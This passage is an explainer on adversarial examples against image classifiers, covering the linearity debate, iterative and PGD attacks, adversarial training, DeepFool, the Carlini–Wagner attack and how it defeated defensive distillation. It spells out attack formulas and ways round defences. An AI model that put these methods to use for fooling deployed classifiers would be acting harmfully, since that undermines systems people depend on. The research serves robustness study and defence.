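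The RBF network also made many mistakes, but with very low confidence. Like the RBF detectors in the PDF experiment, it responds strongly only near particular points. Combining models helped little. An ensemble of twelve maxout networks still had an error rate of 91.1% when the attack targeted the whole ensemble, and 87.9% when it targeted only one member.

### Does linearity cause adversarial examples?

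Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks can be fooled because they behave almost linearly. Szegedy's group had suspected instead that networks are so non-linear that tiny pockets of error lie close to every input. Engineers build networks from linear or nearly linear parts because this makes them easier to train. One common part, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), leaves positive values unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. If the whole network also behaves almost linearly, many tiny changes can add up to a large one, as in the 1,000-pixel example.

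The success of a one-step attack supports this explanation. Goodfellow and colleagues found further support when they moved an image of a digit further and further along the FGSM direction. The logits followed nearly straight lines, and the model misclassified the image over wide, continuous ranges instead of in small pockets. The explanation could also account for transfer, since models that learn the same task may end up with similar weights.

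Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, object that the argument ignores the size of the score. Adding pixels increases the effect of a perturbation, but it can also increase the score that the perturbation has to overcome. They enlarged MNIST digits from 28 by 28 pixels to 200 by 200, which gave a linear SVM 51 times as many inputs, and measured how large a perturbation had to be to make the SVM misclassify 99% of the test digits. The perturbation's ℓ2 length rose from 4.6 to 31, but the typical change per pixel was about 0.16 in both cases, so the extra pixels gave the attacker no advantage.

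How fast the score grows with the number of pixels depends on how well the weights match the image. In this experiment the weights looked like an average 3 minus an average 7, so larger digits produced proportionally larger scores. If the contributions of different pixels mostly cancel instead, the score grows only with the square root of their number, and each added pixel helps the attacker.

Networks with random weights behave in this second way. Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues proved that one step along the gradient very probably flips the answer of such a network, unless it is extremely wide (*A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, 2021). For an input of length √d, the score and the length of the gradient both stay around 1, however large d is. The gradient also hardly changes over distances much shorter than √d, so a step of roughly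 constant length is enough. Montanari and Wu extended the result to networks of any large width and to networks with more layers (*Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations*, 2022). Their proof requires the network to be nearly linear only along the gradient. Both proofs concern untrained networks, so they show that near-linearity can produce adversarial examples, but not how much it matters after training.

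Near-linearity alone is also not enough to produce adversarial examples. Tanay and Griffin constructed two classes of images in which the left half is always noise, while the right half is black in one class and white in the other. A linear SVM trained on them ignores the left half. Following its gradient from an image with a black right half turns that half grey and then white, so the result is a genuine member of the other class rather than an adversarial example.

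Tanay and Griffin's own explanation is that the decision boundary tilts. Images vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others. A boundary can tilt along a direction with little variation and still classify nearly all real images as before, but the tilt brings it much closer to them. In one of their calculations, the data had a variance of 1 in one direction and one millionth in another. Tilting the boundary from 9 to 81 degrees changed the classification of only 0.2% of the points. A point one unit from an untilted boundary would be only 0.16 units from one tilted by 81 degrees.

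In their experiments with linear SVMs, the decision boundary tilted strongly when weak regularisation let the model overfit its training data. *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (2023) offers some support from neural networks. If the training data occupy only some of the available directions, the trained network can have a large gradient in the unused ones, although this does not guarantee an adversarial example.

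Another test measured linearity directly. A ReLU network divides its input space into pieces and is exactly linear within each one. In *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019) calculated where the straight line from an image to its FGSM version crosses from one piece to the next. The line crossed many pieces, though both ends would lie in the same piece if the linear explanation were literally true. In one comparison of normally trained networks, FGSM lines crossed a median of 1.36 times as many pieces per unit of distance as lines in random directions. Using the gradient at the original image to approximate the gradients further along the line also gave an average error of more than 250%.

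Sotoudeh and Thakur also found up to five times fewer linear pieces in networks trained to resist attack. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear.

These measurements rule out the literal version of the linear explanation, but a weaker version may still hold, because the 250% figure does not measure the combined effect of all the pixel changes. FGSM can succeed as long as that combined effect keeps raising the loss, even if individual gradient entries vary widely along the line.

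Researchers still disagree about what causes adversarial examples. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, argue that the cause may be superposition. In superposition, a network represents more features than it has dimensions by letting them overlap, so a change to one feature disturbs others. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, tested this on small linear networks for which they could calculate the best perturbation. Attacks found by gradient steps pointed in almost the same direction as that perturbation, with an average cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 means identical directions. The team regards superposition as a sufficient but not necessary cause of adversarial examples.

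*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) examines the range of inputs that a network assigns to a class. In a standard CIFAR-10 network, the inputs confidently assigned to one class varied in about 3,060 of the 3,072 dimensions, while natural images of a class varied in about 10 by the same measure. A region that spans nearly all the dimensions of the input space lies close to almost any image, including images of other classes.

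### The basic iterative method

FGSM relies on the gradient at a single point, so it can overshoot when the loss surface curves. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, replaced the single step with many small ones:

xᵏ⁺¹ = Clip(xᵏ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xᵏ, y))), starting from x⁰ = x

Kurakin and colleagues called this the basic iterative method (BIM). With pixel values from 0 to 255, each step changes every value by α = 1, and clipping after each step keeps the image within the budget and the valid range. The attack runs for the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε steps, which is 5 steps for ε = 4, 10 for ε = 8, 20 for ε = 16 and 36 for ε = 32. They chose this rule to allow enough steps for a pixel to reach the edge of the budget, but not so many that the experiments would be too slow.

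A model with two inputs shows the benefit of taking several steps. Suppose that changing the inputs by a and b gives a score of 0.3 − a + 5(b − 0.1)², and that the attacker wants a negative score while changing each input by at most ε = 0.4. The original score is 0.35, and increasing either input lowers it at first. FGSM raises both by 0.4, but this takes the second input past the minimum at b = 0.1, and the score is 0.35 again. With steps of 0.1, BIM raises both inputs once and the score falls to 0.2. The gradient for the second input is now zero, so BIM leaves it unchanged and keeps raising the first. After four steps the score is −0.1, and the attack succeeds.

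Kurakin and colleagues also wanted more serious mistakes than an untargeted attack tends to produce. In their least-likely-class method, the attacker picks the class to which the model gives the lowest probability for the original image, y_LL, and lowers the loss for that class:

xᵏ⁺¹ = Clip(xᵏ − α · sign(∇ₓL(xᵏ, y_LL)))

The step size and number of steps are the same as in BIM. The least likely class is usually very different from the true one.

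They compared the methods on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, using the Inception v3 classifier. Even with the smallest budget, ε = 2, FGSM roughly halved the classifier's accuracy. Raising the budget to ε = 32 made little further difference. Accuracy fell almost to zero at ε = 128, but by then the images were unrecognisable even to people. BIM fooled the classifier more often than FGSM at budgets below 48, and its perturbations were finer. The least-likely-class method fooled the classifier on most images even with fairly small budgets.

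### Printing and photographing the images

Kurakin and colleagues printed clean and altered images on an office printer to test whether adversarial examples work outside a computer. They photographed the sheets with a phone in ordinary indoor light, cropped the pictures automatically and ran them through Inception v3. They did not adapt the attacks to the camera.

Each test used 102 images. One set of tests used images picked at random. Another used preselected images that the classifier labelled correctly when clean and incorrectly when altered, with at least 80% confidence both times. The table gives the results for ε = 16. An attack counts as undone if the altered image fooled the classifier in digital form but not as a photograph.

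| Attack | Accuracy on altered files (random images) | Accuracy on photographs of them | Attacks undone (random images) | Attacks undone (preselected images) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 36.3% | 36.4% | 12.5% | 5.1% |
| BIM | 28.4% | 49.0% | 40.4% | 60.0% |
| Least likely class | 1.0% | 60.0% | 72.2% | 87.5% |

The least-likely-class method was the most effective attack on digital files but the least effective on photographs. The classifier misidentified 40% of its photographed images, but it also misidentified 29% of the photographs of their clean originals, so much of the method's apparent success came from printing and photography alone. For FGSM, the figures were about 64% and 20%.

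FGSM's perturbation survives the camera better because it is coarser. It moves almost every pixel by the full 16 levels, which leaves a strong pattern even after some blurring. The iterative attacks make repeated small corrections that leave some pixels well inside the budget. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that these corrections fit the pixels together so precisely that small disturbances ruin the effect. Results on the preselected images fit this explanation, because the camera undid the iterative attacks more often on those images than on random ones, even though the attacks had fooled the classifier with high confidence.

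Tests with simulated distortions support the same conclusion. Changing the brightness or contrast, which shifts the whole image together and preserves the pattern, undid fewer than 5% of FGSM and BIM attacks and fewer than 20% of least-likely-class attacks. Blur, noise and JPEG compression, which alter fine detail, undid up to 80–90% of the iterative attacks.

The results are a lower limit on what an attacker could achieve, since an attack designed for the camera might survive more often. Kurakin and colleagues also showed a few printed FGSM images to a phone app that used a different model, and the app misidentified them too, but they did not measure a success rate.

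### Projected gradient descent

In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) treat the attack as a standard optimisation problem and solve it with projected gradient descent (PGD). For an ℓ∞ budget, PGD takes the same steps as BIM, and BIM's clipping is the projection. The main difference is that PGD starts from a random point within the budget and can be rerun from others. The attacker also chooses the number and size of the steps. On MNIST, with ε = 0.3, Mądry and colleagues usually took 40 steps of 0.01. On CIFAR-10, with ε = 8 on the 0–255 scale, they took 7 or 20 steps of 2.

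The loss surface has many local maxima, points from which every small move lowers the loss. To see how much the starting point matters, Mądry and colleagues took five test images and ran PGD from 100,000 random points around each, continuing until the loss levelled off. For any one image and network, the final losses were close together, with no extreme outliers, whether the network was trained normally or to resist attack.

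The runs reached different maxima, about as far apart as randomly chosen points within the budget. Between two maxima, the loss dipped but stayed well above its value at a random point. The loss surface therefore resembles a range of separate peaks of similar height, and an attacker who climbs any of them does about as well as possible.

Mądry and colleagues conjecture that no attack based only on gradients will find much higher losses than PGD. If so, a network that withstands PGD should also withstand other gradient attacks. They acknowledge that their search could have missed an isolated higher peak. Inputs with similar losses can also receive different labels. On an MNIST network trained to resist attack, accuracy fell from 93.2% against one PGD run of 40 steps to 89.3% against 20 runs of 100 steps each.

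The experiments also show a limit of the linear explanation. Some of the adversarial perturbations pointed partly against the gradient at the original image, so a single FGSM step could not have found them. The match between the perturbations and that gradient weakened as the budget grew.

### Adversarial training

In adversarial training, defenders use these attacks to generate training data. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a maxout network on MNIST with an equal mix of the loss on clean images and the loss on their FGSM versions, recomputing the perturbations as the weights changed. The network's error rate under FGSM fell from 89.4% to 17.9%, although its average confidence in the remaining mistakes was still 81.4%. Training on random noise of the same size hardly helped; the error rates were 86.2% and 90.4% for two types of noise. Random changes barely move the score, so they rarely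 produce a difficult example for the network to learn from.

These tests used the same attack as the training, which makes the defence look stronger than it is. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) used adversarial training on ImageNet to make models resistant to one-step attacks. Some models classified adversarial images more accurately than clean ones. FGSM uses the correct label to compute its perturbation, and the model can learn to infer the label from the resulting pattern, a problem known as label leaking. According to Wiyatno and colleagues, models trained on one-step attacks resist iterative attacks less well, and later work attributed most of their apparent robustness to gradient masking.

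Testing a defence only with FGSM can produce impossibly high accuracy. Mądry and colleagues cite a reported accuracy of 70% at ε = 0.7, where pixel values range from 0 to 1. An attacker who can change every pixel by more than 0.5 can turn every image into the same uniform grey, so no classifier could tell them apart.

Mądry and colleagues therefore train against PGD. With θ for the network's weights, they state the goal as:

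minimise over θ the average of [ maximum over permitted δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner problem is the attack, and the outer problem is ordinary training on the images it produces. For each batch of images, the defender runs PGD against the current network, computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights on the attacked images, and updates the weights. The defender then runs PGD on the next batch against the updated network.

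This procedure treats the perturbation as fixed during the weight update, even though changing the weights also changes which perturbation is worst. Danskin's theorem, from optimisation theory, justifies this. For a smooth loss, following the gradient computed at the worst perturbation downhill lowers the worst-case loss. Real networks do not fully meet the theorem's conditions, because ReLUs have kinks and PGD finds the maximum only approximately. Even so, the loss on attacked training images fell steadily in the experiments.

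The price is more computation. At the step costs given earlier, seven attack steps per batch make training nearly six times as expensive.

| Test of the PGD-trained networks | MNIST accuracy, ε = 0.3 | CIFAR-10 accuracy, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 98.8% | 87.3% |
| FGSM | 95.6% | 56.1% |
| PGD, one run | 93.2% (40 steps) | 50.0% (7 steps) |
| Strongest PGD test | 89.3% (100 steps, 20 runs) | 45.8% (20 steps) |

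With normal training, the same MNIST network had 99.2% accuracy on clean digits and 6.4% under FGSM. On CIFAR-10, normal training reached 95.2% on clean images, so adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by about eight percentage points. Mądry and colleagues called the CIFAR-10 result "still far from satisfactory", and later defences have improved on it.

Network size also matters, because separating whole neighbourhoods of images takes a more complicated boundary than separating the images themselves. Small networks trained against PGD gave every image the same label, even though normal training could make them accurate. Larger networks reached lower losses on attacked images.

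Because PGD training takes a lot of computation, researchers have returned to FGSM. *Fast is better than free* (2020) reports that one-step training can work if each attack starts from a random point. It can also fail through what the paper calls catastrophic overfitting, where accuracy against PGD on the training data suddenly drops to 0%. A defender can limit the damage by checking a small batch with PGD during training and stopping when accuracy collapses.

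*Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) found that a random start does not prevent the collapse at larger budgets. In one comparison, FGSM training without early stopping ended with 0% accuracy under attack, while training with ten PGD steps reached about 50%. Random starts do help at smaller budgets, but the paper's experiments did not support the theory that they help by exposing the network to more varied examples. A random start makes the final perturbation shorter on average, which keeps the network's response closer to the linear behavior FGSM assumes.

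## The smallest change that works: DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack

FGSM, BIM and PGD keep the perturbation within a fixed size limit. An attacker who wants to know how far an image lies from the decision boundary has to solve the minimum-norm problem instead. The first method for solving it on neural networks was slow. DeepFool was fast, and the Carlini–Wagner attack was strong enough to defeat a defence that had stopped earlier attacks.

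### The first search and its cost

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, used the weighted sum described earlier and reran the search for each new value of c, the weight on distance. If c is too high, the search barely moves the image and the label stays the same, while if it is too low, the search reaches the wrong label but moves the image further than necessary.

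Each run used a version of L-BFGS that keeps every pixel between 0 and 1. L-BFGS is an optimiser that estimates a function's curvature from its recent gradients. This procedure would find the true minimum if the loss were convex, or bowl-shaped, but a neural network's loss isn't, so the result is an approximation.

Even so, the search found a close adversarial example for every image tested. On AlexNet, an ImageNet classifier, the typical change per pixel value was 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, less than two brightness levels out of 255. On a small MNIST network, a typical change of 0.065 reduced accuracy on the training images to zero. Random noise 15 times as strong made the digits almost unreadable to people, but a classifier still recognised about half of them.

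Szegedy and colleagues also trained a small MNIST network partly on adversarial examples, which brought its test error below 1.2%. Goodfellow and colleagues considered such training impractical at the time because every new example required a slow optimisation. The DeepFool paper later reported that L-BFGS took more than 50 seconds to alter one small image for one of its CIFAR-10 networks.

### DeepFool: the shortest way to a straight boundary

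*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) starts with a case that can be solved exactly, a linear classifier with two classes. If the classifier's score is f(x) = w·x + b, its decision boundary is the flat surface where f(x) = 0.

The shortest way to a flat surface is perpendicular to it, which here means along w. If the attacker moves the input by −s·w, the score falls from f(x) to f(x) − s‖w‖₂². It reaches zero when s = f(x)/‖w‖₂², so the smallest perturbation is:

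δ = −f(x) · w / ‖w‖₂², with length |f(x)| / ‖w‖₂

If w = (3, 4) and the score is 10, for example, the perturbation is (−1.2, −1.6) and its length is 2.

A neural network's boundary is curved, so DeepFool replaces f with its straight-line approximation at the current point xᵢ and solves that simpler problem exactly:

rᵢ = −f(xᵢ) · ∇f(xᵢ) / ‖∇f(xᵢ)‖₂²

The attacker adds rᵢ to the input, computes the score and gradient at the new point, and repeats until the label changes. This is Newton's method for finding where a function equals zero, applied to a function of many variables. It is also a form of gradient descent that sets the step size automatically, so the attacker doesn't have to choose a budget, step size or penalty constant.

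### A worked example

Suppose a model with two inputs computes the score f(x) = x₁² + 4x₂² − 4 and answers "A" when the score is positive. Its boundary is an ellipse, and the attacker wants to move an input from (2, 1), which is outside the ellipse, to the inside.

| Step | Current point | Score f | Gradient | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 1) | 4 | (4, 8) | (−0.2, −0.4) |
| 2 | (1.8, 0.6) | 0.68 | (3.6, 4.8) | (−0.068, −0.091) |
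| 3 | (1.732, 0.509) | 0.038 | (3.464, 4.075) | (−0.005, −0.005) |
| End | (1.727, 0.504) | 0.0001 | | |

The search is fast because the straight-line approximation gets more accurate as the point nears the boundary. The first step divides the score by about 6, the second by 18 and the third by almost 280.

After three steps, however, the score is still slightly positive and the predicted label is still "A". The surface curves upwards everywhere, so it lies above each of its straight-line approximations. Every step therefore stops just short of the real boundary, and further steps would only bring the point closer without crossing it. To cross it, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues multiply the final perturbation by 1.02. In the example, this overshoot moves the point to (1.722, 0.494), where the score is −0.058 and the label has changed.

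The perturbation is slightly longer than the smallest possible. Its length is 0.566 before the overshoot and 0.577 after it, while the nearest point on the ellipse, at about (1.665, 0.554), is 0.558 away. The shortest path from the starting point meets the boundary at a right angle, but DeepFool's first step follows the gradient at (2, 1), which points in a somewhat different direction from the gradient at the boundary. Later steps take the shortest route from the current point without checking the distance from the start. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues acknowledge that their method is greedy and may miss the smallest perturbation, but they believe it usually comes close.

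### Many classes and other norms

With more than two classes, the attacker has several boundaries to choose from. For each wrong class k, DeepFool computes the gap between its score and the original class's score, and the difference between the two gradients:

f′ₖ = fₖ(xᵢ) − f_original(xᵢ)

w′ₖ = ∇fₖ(xᵢ) − ∇f_original(xᵢ)

The estimated distance to that class's boundary is |f′ₖ| / ‖w′ₖ‖₂. The attacker takes one step towards the class with the shortest distance, then recomputes all the distances. The nearest class isn't always the one with the second-highest score. For example, the boundary of a class that trails by 2 points with a gradient difference of length 1 is about 2 units away, while that of a class that trails by 3 points with a gradient difference of length 3 is only about 1 unit away. Checking every class requires a separate gradient for each, which takes a lot of computation on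 a task such as ImageNet, with its 1,000 classes.

For the ℓ∞ norm, the attacker divides by the ℓ1 norm of the gradient difference and changes every input by the same amount:

rᵢ = (|f′ₖ| / ‖w′ₖ‖₁) · sign(w′ₖ)

This is a sign step like FGSM's, except that its size comes from the estimated distance to the boundary. In the ellipse example, the first three steps lower both inputs by 0.333, 0.064 and 0.003. The total approaches 0.4, which is the true ℓ∞ minimum in this case because the gradient's signs stay the same throughout.

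### How close DeepFool gets

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues compared DeepFool with FGSM and L-BFGS on six networks. They divided each perturbation's ℓ2 length by the image's ℓ2 length and averaged the results. The table gives this average and the time each method needed for one image.

| Network | DeepFool | FGSM | L-BFGS |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet (MNIST) | 0.20 in 0.11 s | 1.0 in 0.02 s | 0.25 in over 4 s |
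| Fully connected (MNIST) | 0.11 in 0.05 s | 0.39 in 0.01 s | 0.12 in over 2 s |
| Network in Network (CIFAR-10) | 0.023 in 1.1 s | 0.12 in 0.18 s | 0.024 in over 50 s |
| LeNet (CIFAR-10) | 0.030 in 0.22 s | 0.13 in 0.05 s | 0.039 in over 7 s |
| CaffeNet (ImageNet) | 0.0027 in 0.51 s | 0.035 in 0.05 s | not tested |
| GoogLeNet (ImageNet) | 0.0019 in 0.80 s | 0.047 in 0.08 s | not tested |

DeepFool found slightly smaller perturbations than L-BFGS in a small fraction of the time, because its search usually needed fewer than three steps. On GoogLeNet, a perturbation with about 1/500 the Euclidean norm of the image was enough to change the predicted class.

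The comparison with FGSM is less fair. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used a single ε for each dataset and network, the smallest that fooled the network on 90% of the images, so most images were changed more than necessary. FGSM is also designed to keep the ℓ∞ norm small, while the table reports ℓ2 norms. When they measured ℓ∞ instead, DeepFool's perturbations were still smaller, but only by a factor of about two to three.

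Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also used the attacks for further training. Five extra passes through DeepFool's altered images increased robustness, measured as the average size of the perturbation needed to fool a network, by about 50% for the MNIST networks and about 40% for Network in Network. Training on FGSM images sometimes reduced robustness, and it raised Network in Network's error on clean images from 11.5% to 21.2%. The researchers suspected that FGSM's perturbations were large enough to actually turn some digits into others. Doubling or tripling DeepFool's perturbations before training also reduced robustness, which supports this explanation.

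These training experiments measured robustness with DeepFool itself, but later tests found that it can miss adversarial examples and so overestimate robustness. In *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, Rony, Hafemann and colleagues (2018) ran DeepFool for up to 100 steps on an undefended MNIST network, and it fooled the network on only 75.4% of the images. On a large undefended CIFAR-10 network with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, accuracy was 38.3% under DeepFool and 0.2% under the Carlini–Wagner attack. DeepFool also did worse on adversarially trained networks. On Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network, its median perturbation was 5.3, compared with 2.1 for Carlini–Wagner.

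### The Carlini–Wagner attack

Carlini and Wagner returned to the penalised form that Szegedy's group had used, but looked for a better loss. They needed a function f that is zero or negative exactly when the model gives the target label t, so that they could minimise:

‖δ‖₂² + c · f(x + δ)

Here c multiplies the loss rather than the distance, so a larger c puts more weight on fooling the model.

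They tried seven functions on MNIST and CIFAR-10. One of the best compares the target's logit with the highest logit of any other class:

f(x′) = max( max over i ≠ t of Z(x′)ᵢ − Z(x′)ₜ, 0 )

If the target's logit is 2 and the highest other logit is 7, f is 5. Once the target's logit is the highest, f drops to 0, and the search can focus on shrinking the perturbation. Cross-entropy, by contrast, keeps falling as confidence in the target rises, even after the attack has succeeded.

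With randomly chosen targets on MNIST, this function gave an average ℓ2 distance of 3.47, compared with 4.35 for cross-entropy. Both always succeeded. A function based on the target's probability instead of its logit succeeded only 55% of the time.

Carlini and Wagner attribute the difference to how the gradients change during the search. As an image moves towards an adversarial example, the target's logit rises in nearly a straight line, so a single value of c can balance distance and loss throughout. The target's probability, however, hardly changes at first and then rises steeply. The attacker needs a very large c to start the search moving, and the average for the probability-based function was about one million. Once the probability starts to rise, the same c makes the loss far outweigh the distance, so the search moves towards the target label without keeping the change to the image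 small.

#### Keeping the pixels valid

Clipping the pixels after every step can interfere with optimisers such as Adam, which carry over information from earlier steps. If the clipping is inside the loss instead, a pixel that goes past the limit has zero gradient, so the optimiser gets no signal to bring it back.

Carlini and Wagner instead optimise a new variable w, which can take any value, and compute each pixel from it:

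x′ = ½(tanh(w) + 1)

The function tanh always lies between −1 and 1, so the pixel always lies between 0 and 1. A w of 0 gives a pixel value of 0.5 and a w of 2 gives 0.98. The full ℓ2 attack is then:

minimise over w: ‖½(tanh(w) + 1) − x‖₂² + c · f(½(tanh(w) + 1))

The choice of method mattered less than the choice of loss function. With the best loss function, the average distance was 3.47 with the new variable, 3.41 with clipping after each step, and 4.11 with clipping inside the loss.

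Image files store brightness in whole-number levels, so the attacker must also round the result. Rounding can undo a very small perturbation. When this happens, Carlini and Wagner change one pixel at a time by one level until the attack works again. This repair never failed in their experiments.

#### Confidence and the search for c

To get a more confident error, the attacker replaces the 0 in the loss with −κ:

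f(x′) = max( max over i ≠ t of Z(x′)ᵢ − Z(x′)ₜ, −κ )

The loss now keeps falling until the target's logit exceeds every other logit by κ. With κ = 0, the attack stops close to the boundary, which suits a search for the smallest perturbation. A larger κ produces a larger perturbation that is more likely to fool other models.

The attacker still has to find c. In a test on MNIST, values below 0.1 rarely produced an adversarial example, while values above 1 always did but made the perturbation larger than necessary. Carlini and Wagner use a binary search for the smallest value that works. The resulting perturbation was within 5% of the size obtained with the best c in 70% of cases, and within 30% in 98%. Each value of c needs its own run of up to 10,000 steps.

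#### Versions for ℓ0 and ℓ∞

The ℓ0 norm has no useful gradient, so the attacker uses the ℓ2 attack to rule out pixels. After each successful run, the attacker multiplies each pixel's change by the gradient of f at that pixel to estimate how much the change helped. The attacker then permanently resets the least useful pixel to its original value and runs the ℓ2 attack again on the rest. When the ℓ2 attack fails, the attacker stops and keeps the last successful result.

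The gradient of the ℓ∞ norm is nonzero only for the largest change to the input. Lowering that change lets another become the largest, and the search can swing back and forth between the two. Carlini and Wagner instead penalise every change above a limit τ. When all changes are below τ, they reduce τ by 10% and continue.

#### Results and running time

All three versions succeeded on every image tested from MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. For the untargeted ℓ∞ attack on ImageNet, the largest change to any pixel averaged 0.004 across images, about one brightness level out of 255.

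Carlini and Wagner reported a large advantage over DeepFool on CIFAR-10, with an average ℓ2 distance of 0.17 against DeepFool's 0.85. Rony and colleagues later tested the same network design and found a much smaller gap, 0.15 for Carlini–Wagner and 0.18 for DeepFool. In their ImageNet test, DeepFool's successful perturbations were smaller on average, 0.38 against 0.47, though it failed on 1.5% of the images. Part of the original gap may therefore have come from the implementation of DeepFool rather than the method.

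The Carlini–Wagner attack is typically 10 to 100 times slower than earlier ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks, according to its inventors, although it never took them more than a few minutes per image. That is fast enough for an attacker with one image to alter, but too slow for adversarial training. Rony and colleagues needed more than 35 hours to attack 1,000 ImageNet images with it.

### How the attack defeated defensive distillation

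Carlini and Wagner designed their attack to test defensive distillation, then one of the most promising defences. Ordinary distillation trains a small network to reproduce the class probabilities of a larger one. For defensive distillation, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues used two networks of the same size and tried to make the second less sensitive to small changes in its input (*Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, 2015).

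The method adds a temperature T to the softmax function:

probability of class i = exp(Zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(Zⱼ/T)

A high temperature evens out the probabilities. With two classes and logits of 5 and 0, the first class gets 99.3% at T = 1 but only 51.2% at T = 100. The defender trains the first network at a high temperature and records its probabilities for each training image. The defender then trains the second network to reproduce these probabilities at the same temperature, and sets T back to 1 when deploying it.

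Papernot and colleagues tested defensive distillation against JSMA, their own attack, which changes a few pixels by a large amount. The defence cut JSMA's success rate from 95.89% to 0.45% on MNIST and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10. They found that distillation could shrink the gradients by a factor of 10³⁰ and took this as a sign that the network had become smoother. Papernot and McDaniel (2016), in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation*, reported that the defence also stopped FGSM.

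#### Why earlier attacks failed

The gradients had shrunk for another reason. A network trained at T = 100 has to produce logits about 100 times larger than usual to give confident answers. In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) found that the absolute values of the logits added up to an average of 5.8 in an ordinary network and 482 in a distilled one.

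When the defender then sets the temperature back to 1, these huge logits go into the softmax unscaled. If the correct class's logit is 500 higher than the next highest, every other class has a probability of about 10⁻²¹⁷ or less. Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds this to zero, and the gradient becomes zero too. But multiplying all the logits by 100 doesn't change which one is highest, so it doesn't move the decision boundary. The adversarial examples still exist, but L-BFGS and DeepFool can't find them because they have no gradient to follow, an effect called gradient masking.

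JSMA failed for the same reason when its inventors applied it to the probabilities. A version that uses logits avoids the zero gradients but treats all changes in the logits as equally important. Raising a very unlikely class's logit from −100 to −90 has no practical effect on the answer, but it can make JSMA reject a useful pixel. Distillation makes these irrelevant changes 100 times larger.

The first successful attack on the defence needed only small changes to JSMA. Carlini and Wagner divided the logits by T before applying the softmax, which restored the gradients, and simplified the rule for choosing pixels. The modified attack produced the chosen wrong label for 96.4% of MNIST images and changed 4.7% of the pixels on average. It succeeded 86% of the time against an ordinary network, so the distilled network was, if anything, slightly easier to fool with this attack.

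Dividing the logits by T didn't rescue FGSM, which still failed, and Carlini and Wagner could not explain why.

#### Results with the stronger attack

The Carlini–Wagner attack uses logits directly, so it doesn't depend on the softmax. It succeeded on every image against distilled networks, in all three norms. The table shows the average perturbation needed to produce a randomly chosen wrong label.

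| Norm | MNIST, ordinary | MNIST, distilled | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 (pixels) | 16 | 19 | 13 | 15 |
| ℓ2 | 1.76 | 2.2 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| ℓ∞ | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.013 | 0.023 |

Carlini and Wagner concluded that distillation added almost no protection. Most of the results support this, although the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ distances on CIFAR-10 nearly doubled. Even then, the perturbations remained small.

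Papernot's group had found that raising the temperature strengthened the defence against JSMA, whose success rate on MNIST fell from 91% at T = 1 to 24% at T = 5 and 0.5% at T = 100. Carlini and Wagner saw the same pattern with JSMA. With their own ℓ2 attack, temperature had no visible effect on the distance to the nearest adversarial example (the correlation was −0.05). Raising the temperature had made JSMA fail more often without making the network more robust.

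Carlini and Wagner also defeated the defence without using its gradients, by attacking an ordinary MNIST network and trying the resulting adversarial examples on a distilled one. Examples that only just fool the first network often fail on the second, so they raised the confidence margin κ. Between two ordinary networks, almost all the examples transferred once κ reached about 20. The distilled network required a larger margin, but the success rate reached 100% at κ = 40. They recommend this test for any new defence because it works even if the defence blocks the gradients.

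The defenders later revised their method to deal with the numerical problems, according to the survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018).

### Separating direction from size

The Carlini–Wagner attack is slow mainly because it has to search for c. Rony and colleagues found that the best value varied between MNIST images from 2⁻¹¹ to 2⁵, a factor of about 65,000, so no single setting suits all images. Two later attacks don't use c.

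Rony and colleagues' Decoupled Direction and Norm (DDN) attack uses the gradient only to choose the perturbation's direction. The attacker takes a step to raise the loss, then rescales the whole perturbation to a chosen ℓ2 length ε. If the current image fools the model, the attacker shortens ε by 5%; otherwise, they lengthen it by 5%. The image therefore moves back and forth across the boundary while the direction improves. On MNIST, 100 steps gave perturbations within 5% of the length that the Carlini–Wagner attack reached with about 54,000 gradient computations. On ImageNet, DDN's perturbations were shorter on average (0.38 against 0.47), and attacking 1,000 images took less than 10 minutes instead of 35 hours. DDN succeeded on 99.6% of those images with 100 steps and on all of them with 300.

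That speed made adversarial training with minimum-norm attacks practical. Rony and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on DDN's images, and its accuracy was 67.6% under the strongest of three attacks with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. Mądry and colleagues' network reached 56.1%, but they had trained it against ℓ∞ attacks, so the comparison favours DDN.

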